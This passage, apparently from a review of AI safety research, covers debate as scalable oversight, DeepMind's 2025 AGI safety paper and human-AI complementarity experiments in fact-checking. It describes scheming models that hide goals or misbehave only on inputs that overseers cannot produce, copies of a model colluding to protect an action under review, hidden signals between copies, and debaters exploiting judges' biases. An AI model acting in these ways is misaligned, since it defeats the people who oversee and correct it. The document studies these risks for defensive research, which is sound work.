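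Debate's success depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge could. In all five pairings, even where debate failed, the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them. That alone did not make a critic useful, because the judge could check solutions too.

This helps explain the 2024 results, although Elasky and colleagues warn that their test does not transfer directly to debates with assigned sides. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself, it had no better checker to learn from. When it ignored correct rebuttals in the logic puzzles, it was also failing to check what it had been told.

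Adding a critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions, the error that matters most for training. In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed roughly the same. As in DeepMind's experiment, further argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, verdicts after the opening statements matched those after the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once and the judge decides. They do not claim that replies would be useless in training, where debaters might learn from the extra turns.

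In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after seeing the critic's output came within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have got almost the same reward signal from the critic alone. The judge is meant for cases where the critic can't be trusted, but these critics weren't rewarded for misleading the judge. A critic trained to win might invent objections to good solutions, and the judge's checking would then matter much more than it did here.

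Elasky and colleagues advise developers to test whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic, before relying on debate. The first test needs problems with known answers. These exist for programming, but not for designing a scientific experiment or a long-term plan, the kinds of work the researchers ultimately want to supervise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The three that succeeded involved the most capable models, so general ability may explain some of the pattern.

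### Wider gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the outcome of oversight changes with the abilities of the overseer and the model it oversees. They studied debate and three other games, in which a model had to find a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, spot sabotage in code, or stop another model from escaping in a simulated company.

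For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They then gave each model separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game. If an overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

In debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by choosing the right answer. Both debaters are its opponents, including the one defending the truth. The debaters argued about 80 questions over three rounds, with 20 questions each from TruthfulQA, BoolQ, QuALITY and PrOntoQA. The judge could not see any article.

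Models with greater general capability were better judges on every set except BoolQ, where the results were mostly flat. But debaters' ratings stayed about the same however capable they were, so replacing both debaters with stronger ones neither misled the judge more often nor helped it. Engels and colleagues expected this, since the two debaters work against each other. They found it promising because a specialised judge might still judge well even when faced with extremely persuasive systems.

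The result is less encouraging for human judges. Models can become better judges as they improve, but people's abilities stay roughly fixed. Debate would therefore have to become more useful as the debaters improve, which is what Shah and colleagues said they needed, and a flat line means it does not. Khan and colleagues had found a clear improvement on stories, while Kenton and colleagues found a weak one on a wider range of questions, so the evidence from prompted debaters gets less favourable as the range widens.

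Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance of success if developers split a large gap in ability into several steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Five steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 59% of the time. But using more steps also makes the gap at each step smaller, and the best number of steps depends on how quickly the two sides' skills grow.

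For a gap of 400 rating points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. These rates are hard to compare directly because a judge who flips a coin between two answers in a debate is right half the time, whereas random play in the other games almost never wins. As the gap grows, the estimate for debate settles at around 50%. The estimates for a 400-point gap also come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

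## The 2025 AGI safety paper: debate as one method of amplified oversight

In April 2025, DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its general approach to preventing AI systems from seriously harming humanity. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for systems as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they think it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. They concentrate on misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system itself knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Debate is part of their answer to misalignment. They describe the approach as a research agenda with many open problems.

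### From informed to amplified oversight

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad sense. They count a system as misaligned if it causes harm for a reason that is present in the system or its training and that its designers would not endorse. The system does not have to be able to state this reason, as long as researchers could in principle detect it in the network's internal activity. If a chatbot jokes about death with someone at a funeral, but nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke counts as a mistake because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

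If the reason for a harmful output is inside the system, an overseer who knew everything the system knew would also know that reason, and would reject the output if they judged it correctly. Shah and colleagues call this principle informed oversight. It would be enough to rule out misalignment, but not every kind of harm. For example, a system might design a new compound with destructive properties that no one, including the system, had foreseen, and complete knowledge of its reasoning would not help the overseer.

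Amplified oversight is a more modest goal, because it deals with one input and one output at a time. A person's feedback should be as good as it would be if that person

1. understood all the reasons why the system produced the output, and
2. could reflect without limit on the right decision.

This standard applies to the feedback, so the judge does not have to reach that level of understanding. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses Move 37 to illustrate the difficulty. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played this move, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Even Go experts did not realise how good it was at the time, so an expert rating the move might have discouraged it. A judge who understood AlphaGo's reasons would have rated it correctly, but a judge who understood very little might also have done so after watching an equally strong opponent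 fail to find a good reply.

The 2025 paper traces misalignment to two sources, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and amplified oversight addresses only the first. Specification gaming comes from a flawed reward, as with the robot arm that flipped its block upside down. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations.

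An example adapted from the paper shows the difference. A model writes code, programmers review it, and the developers reward the model for every change that goes into use. The reviewers miss some subtle faults, so the model is also rewarded for code that merely looks good. Amplified oversight could correct this by exposing the faults. But even if the reviewers then catch every fault, the model may have learned the goal of writing good code or the goal of getting its code accepted, and in training both lead to the same actions. They lead to different actions when the developers later give the model more permissions and it finds a way to deploy code without review. Better judgements of the training examples could not have revealed which goal the model had, because it behaved well in all of them.

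### From human ratings to debate

Shah and colleagues present debate as the result of fixing one weakness after another in simpler methods. Some tasks need no amplified oversight, because a program can check the answer or people can easily demonstrate what they want. For other tasks, demonstrations take a lot of work to produce, and they don't show which of two answers is better. RLHF deals with both problems by having people compare the model's outputs, since recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one.

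RLHF stops working when people can no longer recognise a good answer. The paper's example is an AI system that drafts contracts as long as the supply contract described earlier. A second AI system could point to a flaw in a few lines for a person to judge. Several groups have found that such critiques help people find mistakes in summaries and code.

But a critique can also be wrong. In the supply contract, a lawyer shown only the clause on page 2,918 would have no reason to look for the definition on page 14 that seems to make it harmless. Somebody has to criticise the critique, and then perhaps the reply, which leads to a debate. Debate differs from asking a model to explain itself because the explanation has to withstand an opponent that gains by finding fault with it.

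The judge in a debate sees only one path through the possible arguments, so a dishonest debater can call a statement true in one line of argument and false in another, depending on which helps. Cross-examination limits this by putting questions to a fresh copy of the debater. In the theoretical model, it also extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. A debater can commit to a solution too long to write out, because a fresh copy can state any single entry on request and the judge can check whether a few entries are consistent.

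Cross-examination does not stop a debater from using obfuscated arguments. Shah and colleagues also cite a suggestion that Irving and Amanda Askell made in 2019, that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. If so, experiments with people are essential, because the theory does not establish whether people are above that level.

Moving from critique to debate also does not address biases that affect simple judgements. Amplified oversight breaks a hard question into simpler ones that people can hopefully answer, but people may be systematically wrong about those too. For instance, raters might prefer longer answers, especially when they are tired and the content is hard to assess. If such biases turned out to matter, DeepMind might try to model and correct for them, which the paper calls an ambitious approach.

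### Alternatives to debate

Two older proposals also use AI systems to extend human judgement. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. For the supply contract, a model might report what each section requires of the buyer, and a person would put the reports together. Training on the combined answers then produces a more capable assistant for the next, harder question. At least at first, the person does all the combining.

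Recursive reward modelling uses RLHF to train assistants on simpler tasks, then uses those assistants to help people evaluate harder ones. For example, to help a lawyer rate a system that drafts contracts, one assistant might learn to find the definition that governs a clause and another to notice when two clauses conflict. It is difficult to decide which simpler tasks to train the assistants on. Both methods have much in common with debate, but neither relies on an opponent whose reward depends on exposing mistakes.

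In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers instead accept that human feedback is flawed and try to arrange training so that a strong model learns the right behaviour from it anyway. Suppose a lawyer correctly labels 80% of contracts as sound or unsound. Developers hope the model will learn to recognise sound contracts and ignore the lawyer's errors. But it could also learn to predict what the lawyer will say, which would fit the labels better. Developers can change the network's design or its training objective to favour the first outcome, but they have no theory for predicting which changes will work.

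Some researchers have tried to avoid human labels by looking for a model's beliefs inside the network. One method searches for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that many other features pass this test. A feature that tracks whether a particular character in a story believes the statement could also pass, if the character is consistent. Google DeepMind reported in a 2024 summary that several of these methods had found features of this general kind instead of the model's beliefs.

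### Why the team chose debate

Shah and colleagues wrote that they planned "to focus our work most heavily on debate" and gave two main reasons. Theory lets researchers study some aspects of debate before superhuman AI exists, and language models let them test how parts of it work in practice. They said debate's theoretical properties also made them more hopeful about improving feedback through debate than about understanding generalisation well enough to rely on it.

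Their preference therefore depends more on theorems than on experiments. In the same paper, they review the experiments and find the results mixed. When debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate had not significantly improved on a weak judge's own answers. In a project where people with no coding experience judged debates about code, the results were mostly negative. Training models to debate had improved judges' accuracy only modestly. The team was relying on an advantage it had not yet observed. Still, these results do not count decisively against debate, because nobody had yet tested it with well-trained debaters and competent judges on suitable tasks.

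The paper contrasts debate with weak-to-strong generalisation, but does not explain why the team preferred debate to iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling, which are also meant to improve the feedback. One plausible reason is that debate had by then received much more theoretical work, some of it by the team.

It is difficult to find a good task for testing debate, because RLHF already handles simple tasks well and current models argue too badly about very complex ones for training to get started. Debate also requires more than ordinary RLHF, since debaters have to learn strategies that span several turns and judges have to weigh opposing arguments rather than just pick the better of two answers. Human judges can reason well enough to do this but have limited patience, while AI judges may need a lot of extra training. Shah and colleagues proposed debates about difficult programming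 problems or factual accuracy, with human experts as judges. In the longer term, they imagined scientists judging a debate between AI systems about the best design for a new carbon-capture technology.

### How a debate becomes a reward

Rohin Shah described one version of the training procedure in an informal exchange. It works for any task with an input and an output, from answering a question to acting as an agent:

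1. The model produces two outputs for the same input.
2. Two copies of the model debate which output is better, each defending the one assigned to it.
3. A judge picks the winner.
4. The winning debater receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1.
5. The two outputs become a training example for the original task, with the winner's output marked as the better one.

One verdict therefore trains the model both to argue and to do the task. The fifth step works as it would if a human rater had compared the two outputs, so developers could use debate with their existing training methods.

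Shah first said he hoped the debaters would say which output was better. Someone pointed out that a debater assigned the worse output has no reason to admit it. Shah agreed that his statement was wrong for the procedure he had described, and said he instead hoped the debate would bring out the relevant information and the judge would choose correctly. He suggested that the first debater could choose which output to defend rather than being assigned one. It would then gain by picking the better one, as in the original 2018 game.

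The purpose, in Shah's words, is to "provide a reward signal that the AI cannot hack". The debaters' abilities limit how good the signal can be, so they should ideally be copies of the model that does the task. He hoped this would mainly reduce reward hacking, but probably also scheming, in which a model hides its real goals from its developers.

A sceptic in the same exchange thought better rewards would mostly make AI systems more useful. If flawed rewards were going to produce catastrophic behaviour, the sceptic argued, earlier and weaker systems would probably exploit them in less harmful ways first, and developers would notice. Shah was less sure, and thought bad rewards might have a large effect on scheming. He did not expect scheming to take developers by surprise either, though he agreed that it was somewhat more likely to do so. He also saw a safety benefit in usefulness itself,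 because better training would let developers get the same performance from smaller models, which he thought were less likely to scheme.

Another critic asked how debate could apply to an agent that acts over a long period, and whether people would have to keep stopping it to hold a debate. Shah answered that the debate can take place after the agent has finished. This is enough for training, where the reward can be given later, but a debate held afterwards cannot prevent a harmful action during deployment.

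### Debate in training and monitoring

Debates take a lot of resources, and a choice between two outputs gives the model at most one bit of information to learn from, however much the judge had to read. Shah and colleagues therefore want to use amplified oversight sparingly and have AI judges that need fewer resources assess a much larger number of outputs. These judges can refer difficult cases to better ones, whereas amplified oversight has to produce a verdict. This works only if the judges can estimate their own uncertainty accurately, which Gleave and Irving's reward models did poorly in 2022.

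Judges that need few resources are also meant to help with goal misgeneralisation, because developers can use them to train the model on many more situations. Developers look for inputs that make the model fail, then train it to behave well on them. But a scheming model could misbehave only on inputs that developers cannot produce, such as those containing the prime factors of a particular number too large for anyone to factor. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody could find them in advance, so the situation would never come up in a training debate. One possible remedy is to alter the network's internal activity so that the model behaves as if it had seen the factors.

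Once a model is in use, a monitor that needs few resources would check the model's actions and send the most suspicious ones to monitors that need more, which might use amplified oversight. This monitoring is part of what the paper calls its second line of defence, also known as AI control, which is meant to limit harm if training has produced a misaligned model. Developers treat the model like an employee they do not trust, restricting its permissions, recording its actions and running it behind software barriers.

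None of these restrictions depends on debate, but monitoring may come to depend on it. Shah and colleagues say that people can usually recognise unsafe outputs from current systems, but that future systems may require amplified oversight. The safeguards against a failure of training would then rely partly on the same methods as training. They also recommend that monitors make different errors from the techniques used in training, because a monitor's main purpose is to catch what training missed. If developers used the same kind of debate for both, an argument that misled the judge in training could also mislead the monitor.

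The monitor's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to recognise actions that could be catastrophic, while a training judge also has to distinguish good work from slightly better work. A debate method too unreliable for training might therefore still be useful for monitoring.

Collusion is harder to rule out. Shah suggested using trained debaters to examine especially suspicious actions. The sceptic who had questioned the value of better rewards replied that this would mean having an untrusted model monitor itself. In training, the reward makes the two copies of the model compete. But if the model has a goal of its own, both copies share it, and in real use they might protect the action they are supposed to examine.

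The paper's precautions against colluding judges could also help here. Developers can reword the outputs before the judge sees them, which makes it harder for one copy to send a hidden signal to another. They can also plant examples of bad behaviour and check whether the judge reports them. Collusion is difficult because the judge must overlook bad behaviour almost every time. If it reported even half of the cases, developers would probably discover the problem or train it away.

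### Shah's replies to critics

Critics have asked whether amplified oversight assumes what it is meant to achieve. One objected that either the judge or the opposing debater would already have to care about the truth. Shah replied that the debaters don't have to, because the rules are supposed to make honesty the winning strategy for any sufficiently capable model, whatever its goals. He agreed that the judge has to aim for the right verdict, but considered that a reasonable assumption. The critic accepted this assumption for human judges but not for AI judges.

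Shah and colleagues propose using the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, to judge the next one. The critic doubted that any existing model was fully aligned and expected each generation to be at most as well aligned as the last. Shah thought alignment could either improve or worsen between generations. It might improve because a more capable model may be better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers could use these to train its successor. Neither offered evidence from a series of real models.

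Shah pointed out that the theorems often show that honesty is always a winning move, but not that it is the only one. In the 2023 theory, for example, the completeness condition guarantees that an honest Alice can win when her answer is right. It does not by itself prevent a dishonest Alice from winning with the same right answer and a misleading argument. If both strategies win equally often, training will not favor the honest one. This matters more if developers want the debate to reveal the model's real reasons than if they only want to reward the right answer. Shah added that, in any case, reinforcement learning may not find the strategy the theory predicts.

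#### Reasons that models cannot explain

In the comments on Google DeepMind's 2024 summary, a reader argued that an unexplained sense that something is unlikely can be more accurate than an argument. A system limited to arguments would then be weaker than one that can also act on its hunches. Shah strongly agreed that this was a problem and said the team's theorists were working on it. The 2025 paper says that amplified oversight methods should take such hunches into account but does not explain how. Its definition of amplified oversight covers all the system's reasons, while debate can directly use only those that a debater can put into words.

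The same reader also described an inventor who shows a manager a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. The box does power a device, and the manager finds this convincing. An employee knows that such machines are impossible, but the manager doesn't know the physics. Shah suggested several ways for the employee to win:

- Point out that the demonstration shows only that the box can produce some electricity.
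- Break the physics down into smaller claims until one of them predicts the result of an experiment that the manager can carry out.
- Cross-examine a copy of the inventor that has not seen the debate, and get it to admit in another context that perpetual motion is impossible.
- Explain the trick, which the employee should know if the two debaters are copies of the same model.

The manager might reach the right verdict without ever understanding why perpetual motion is impossible, and Shah regarded this as an important aim of debate. He also acknowledged that breaking the claim down may run into obfuscated arguments, and that the employee cannot explain the trick if neither debater knows how it works. If the inventor sincerely believes the box works, the case is outside debate's purpose, which is to get the best answer the AI's knowledge allows. This fits the paper's definition of misalignment,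 under which an error the system cannot detect is a mistake rather than misalignment.

#### Whether results will carry over to stronger systems

One critic said no experiment on current systems could show that debate would still work with far more capable ones. Even if refuting lies is easier than telling them today, that might change. Shah partly agrees. In December 2025 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he first worried about misalignment because people would struggle to oversee superhuman models and follow their arguments. Current systems do not yet pose this problem, so he considered their good behaviour weak evidence of how well alignment methods will handle it.

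He was still fairly optimistic, because he thought researchers could study the difficulty of oversight in advance and improve their methods as it grew. The 2025 paper assumes that AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort behind them. If that holds, methods only have to work for the next few stages of development, although these could pass quickly. Shah similarly said, in a passage quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, a LessWrong post about the interview, that his team often looks between three months and five years ahead.

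Gradual progress helps only if researchers notice when their methods begin to fail. When a debate persuades a judge of something false, the verdict looks like any other unless the researchers already know the right answer. They can test debate on questions with known answers, but those may not resemble the questions they will eventually need it for. Shah accepts that methods that work on systems that cannot take control from people will at some point have to work on systems that can. He expects this step to be much smaller than the one from DeepMind's Gemini 3 to superintelligence.

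Geoffrey Irving, who by June 2026 was chief scientist of a new research organisation, Resolution, was more worried. According to Reed's summary of an interview recorded that month, Irving thought AI companies' alignment plans might work, but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working as systems went from human-level to superhuman. He wanted to slow AI development and pursue a much wider range of theoretical and experimental research. He and Shah agree that success with current models proves little, and differ mainly on whether researchers can safely learn the rest as they develop more capable systems.

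#### No estimate of failure

Another critic complained that the 2025 paper includes no estimate of how likely amplified oversight is to fail, and does not cover what DeepMind would do if it failed or whether it would then be too late to pause AI development. Without this information, outsiders cannot easily judge whether society should let the company continue. Shah accepted this reading of the paper and said he almost never calls it a plan. He also argued that plans outside the AI safety community do not usually include such estimates. His example was the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which he expected had no long section on what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked.

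The critic confirmed that the Baruch Plan had no such section but thought the comparison failed. Everyone could see that the nuclear arms race would continue if the plan collapsed, but nobody outside DeepMind knows what the company would do if debate stopped working. Shah has said that he repeatedly forecasts risks some way ahead and works out how to address them. He believes the paper's methods could work even for superintelligence but expects problems that nobody has foreseen. This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it does not answer the critic. Like the 2022 documents, the paper names no result that would make the team give up on debate.

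### What changed since 2022

The 2025 paper keeps much of the 2022 plan under new names. The earlier slides put scalable oversight under outer alignment and red-teaming under inner alignment. The paper makes almost the same division, with amplified oversight addressing specification gaming and robust training addressing goal misgeneralisation. Interpretability still has a supporting role. Debaters might use it to show that an opponent is lying, much as Shah and Irving hoped in 2022. Shah and colleagues add a warning that if developers train a model against an interpretability tool, the model may learn to defeat it, so they can no longer rely on the tool to check the finished model.

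The paper is more exact about what oversight should achieve than Shah and Irving were in 2022, when they accepted any protocol in which models criticised themselves. Its two conditions for amplified oversight are stricter, because a model can criticise itself without bringing the judge closer to a fully informed decision. DeepMind intends to keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, but leaves open what they would do. It says they may delegate more of their judgements as they come to trust the AI.

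The largest change in the 2025 paper is that it devotes much more attention to limiting the damage if oversight and training fail. The 2022 plan depended heavily on oversight steering training away from a misaligned system early enough. In 2024, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its main bets did not necessarily form a systematic way of dealing with the risk, and said that it was revising its approach. The 2025 paper assumes that even good oversight and robust training will leave some gaps.

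These safeguards may matter sooner than debate. Shah told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that DeepMind would probably rely on AI control in the medium term to argue that Gemini is safe, at least for misalignment and internal use. He also said his team now needed people who could build known safety measures into Gemini more than it needed people who wanted to work out the ideal method. Better oversight could improve the monitors that control depends on, but a safety argument based on control does not require debate to have produced an aligned model.

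## Helping human raters with AI assistance

Some of DeepMind's safety researchers took a more direct route to amplified oversight, in which a person rates the output with help from an AI assistant. Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist on the team, outlined this work in a short talk, *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024). She was looking for situations in which people and AI together rate more accurately than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity. She had no results yet, but said the main obstacle was that assistance can raise raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate when the assistant is wrong.

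Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) introduced the project in a December post called *Human-AI Complementarity*. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reported the experiments in a paper of the same name.

### Checking a chatbot's facts

The raters judged whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. The team chose this task because people find it hard and because accuracy is less open to dispute than quality. The 1,918 test sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

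The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. To check whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, it quotes one page on how much adults need (40 mg a day) and another on how much 100 g of strawberries contain (58.8 mg). The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted reports and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of the remaining reports with that verdict. If 24 out of 40 reports have the verdict "accurate", the final verdict is "accurate" with 60% confidence.

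The team recruited its raters through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, without selecting for skill at fact-checking. In the first round, 475 people worked without the assistant but could search the web, and they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6% (84.7% in the paper's appendix), still below the AI's 87.7%.

### Dividing the sentences by confidence

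Although the AI was more accurate overall, people did better on the sentences where its confidence was low. Hybridisation uses this difference by sending some items to people and leaving the rest to the AI. Jain and colleagues gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Sentences | AI rates everything | People rate the uncertain ones |
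|---|---|---|
| 1,638 with confidence above 62% | 1,513 right | 1,513 right (AI) |
| 280 with confidence of 62% or lower | 169 right | 200 right (people) |
| All 1,918 | 1,682 right (87.7%) | 1,713 right (89.3%) |

People gained 31 correct verdicts on the uncertain sentences, and the AI kept its advantage on the others. The gain was statistically significant, but it may be somewhat smaller on new sentences because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. Dividing the sentences by the AI's confidence works only if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which was not the case for the reward models that Gleave and Irving tested in 2022.

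### What the raters should see

The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people rate the 280 uncertain sentences, even though it was less accurate than they were. Ten groups of about 72 raters each took part. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the assistant's report, and one saw two opposing reports. The table shows the share of correct ratings for five of the groups.

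| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

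Jain and colleagues do not report the 45% figure, but it can be calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. It is a clear case of over-reliance, which means that raters defer to the AI and, when it is wrong, do worse than they would have done alone. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw the full report with its confidence added, or only its verdict and confidence. Showing the verdict alone did not cause significant over-reliance. Raters had read several warnings that the assistant could be misleading, and in a separate test, paying a bonus for accuracy did not stop over-reliance.

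Quotations were the only form of assistance that helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the assistant sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, while raters who saw only the evidence could reach their own conclusions.

Quotations were also the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). But the researchers compared nine forms with the unaided group. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would still be about one in five.

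The two opposing reports were a one-turn debate, with one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. A single full report caused over-reliance but the opposing reports did not, so seeing an opposing case seems to stop raters from deferring to the AI. However, the opposing reports also removed the benefit of assistance when the AI was right, a problem known as under-reliance, and raters who saw them did significantly worse than those who saw quotations. These raters may have ignored the reports, which contained twice as much text as the next longest form of assistance. This was a weak test of debate because the team had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides and neither report responded to the other.

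### Raters who improve with practice

To measure how much assistance adds to hybridisation, the team collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. Their majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Accuracy on the whole set was then 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people rated the uncertain sentences.

Much of this improvement may have come from practice. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while the team had opened the new round to everyone who had taken part since. In a third round, when the raters had more experience, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Hybridisation now reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations, a negligible difference. Showing raters the full report with its confidence score now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

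These experiments therefore give more support to hybridisation than to assistance. An assistant that helps beginners can hold back experienced raters, so a developer would have to keep testing it as the raters improve.

### Correcting for raters' biases

Giving raters better information does not remove their biases. In their 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues list several that could distort the feedback used in training. People may give too much weight to what they read first or last, agree too readily with statements put to them, avoid risk, or neglect the long term. They also favour answers that match their own opinions, which may be why reward models learn to reward flattery and agreement. A model in training can exploit these biases, as well as the preference for longer answers mentioned earlier.

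Shah and colleagues suggest either avoiding situations where biases are extreme or correcting for the biases by "inverting" a model of human behaviour. Inverting the model means working backwards from what people chose to what they would have chosen without the bias.

The correction for length could be a small change to the RLHF formula given earlier, in which the probability of preferring the first of two outputs is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Each reward r would become r + bL, where L is the output's length in hundreds of words and b measures the raters' bias. If two answers are equally good, one is 100 words longer, and raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, then b is about 0.4, because e^0.4 is roughly 60/40. After estimating b, the developer trains the model on r alone, so the two answers count as equal.

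It is hard to know whether the two answers were equally good. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so the raters' choices alone do not show how much of their preference for longer answers is reasonable. Shah and colleagues add that new biases may become relevant as rating gets harder.

### Debates with human judges

Debaters could exploit the same biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or changing where information first appeared. On average, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. If 60%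 of judges would otherwise have chosen the true culprit, about 69% would when the honest side used these techniques, and about 51% would when the dishonest side did. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these techniques, but a trained opponent might be able to counter them and might also learn to use them.

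There is some evidence that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement. Judges who discarded their prior beliefs and guessed would be right 50% of the time, so debate took them only 7.6 points beyond guessing. Still, they did better than DeepMind's raters did with opposing reports. The debaters here could answer each other over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words.

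Combining several judges helped more. When groups voted after the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate before giving their final answers added no significant improvement. Confident judges were also right more often. Among judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore apply hybridisation to debates as well, by accepting confident verdicts and sending the rest to more judges.

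DeepMind's results suggest that a debate should show the judge quotations and other checkable evidence, and put less emphasis on the AI's own conclusion. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment also said they relied mostly on quotations. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), an ideal judge would start without an opinion and not know which side the untrusted model favours. Keeping the model's preference from the judge is easy when the rules assign the sides. In open debate, where one debater defends the model's own answer, the developer would have to hide which debater that is.

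### When models overtake their raters

Even perfect hybridisation, which divides the items between the AI and people in the best possible way, can only achieve an accuracy of A + Ω, where A is the share of items the AI alone gets right and Ω is the share that people get right and the AI gets wrong. Since Ω cannot exceed 1 − A, the most that people can add shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they can add at most one percentage point.

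The gains were already small when Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind paper with Bridgers, helped test the idea on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of them, the majority vote of human raters on 49.9%, and hybridisation on 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, but the AI's confidence did not reliably show which ones. On the tests of deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because a person would never check an answer that was confident but wrong.

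Jain later left DeepMind and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that works on complementarity. His 2026 paper with Shi, Christ and colleagues, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, covers 3,957 items on which people and models were more evenly matched, including lies told by models and unsafe plans. Groups of three human raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so assigning each item to whichever was right would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and types of assistance. Even with the best rule for dividing the work in each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the more accurate of the two.

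Assistance made people's errors more like Sonnet's. On the items Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, but groups that saw its three most likely answers, with reasons for each, were right only 20.6% of the time. This drop occurred even though the interface offered alternatives, showed them in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence. Shi and colleagues caution that the groups may have differed in other ways, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop. They did not test debate, in which an opponent would attack the wrong answer.

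These results still give developers a reason to keep people involved. If someone could always pick the correct answer when either a person or a model gave it, they would have been right on 78 to 79% of the test items, compared with 74.9% when picking between Sonnet and Gemini. The two models' mistakes were more alike than a person's and a model's, so a second model cannot fully replace a human rater.

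Jain and colleagues expect human judgement to remain necessary after AI becomes the more accurate rater, because a scheming AI might sabotage the ratings and people have to be the authority on what they value. But raters may still miss subtle errors in a superhuman system's work. Researchers will also find it harder to measure whether assistance helps, because they need experts to supply the right answers. Once an AI's ratings are as good as the experts', researchers can no longer tell from a disagreement which one is wrong.

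## Prover-estimator debate, 2025, and its 2026 correction

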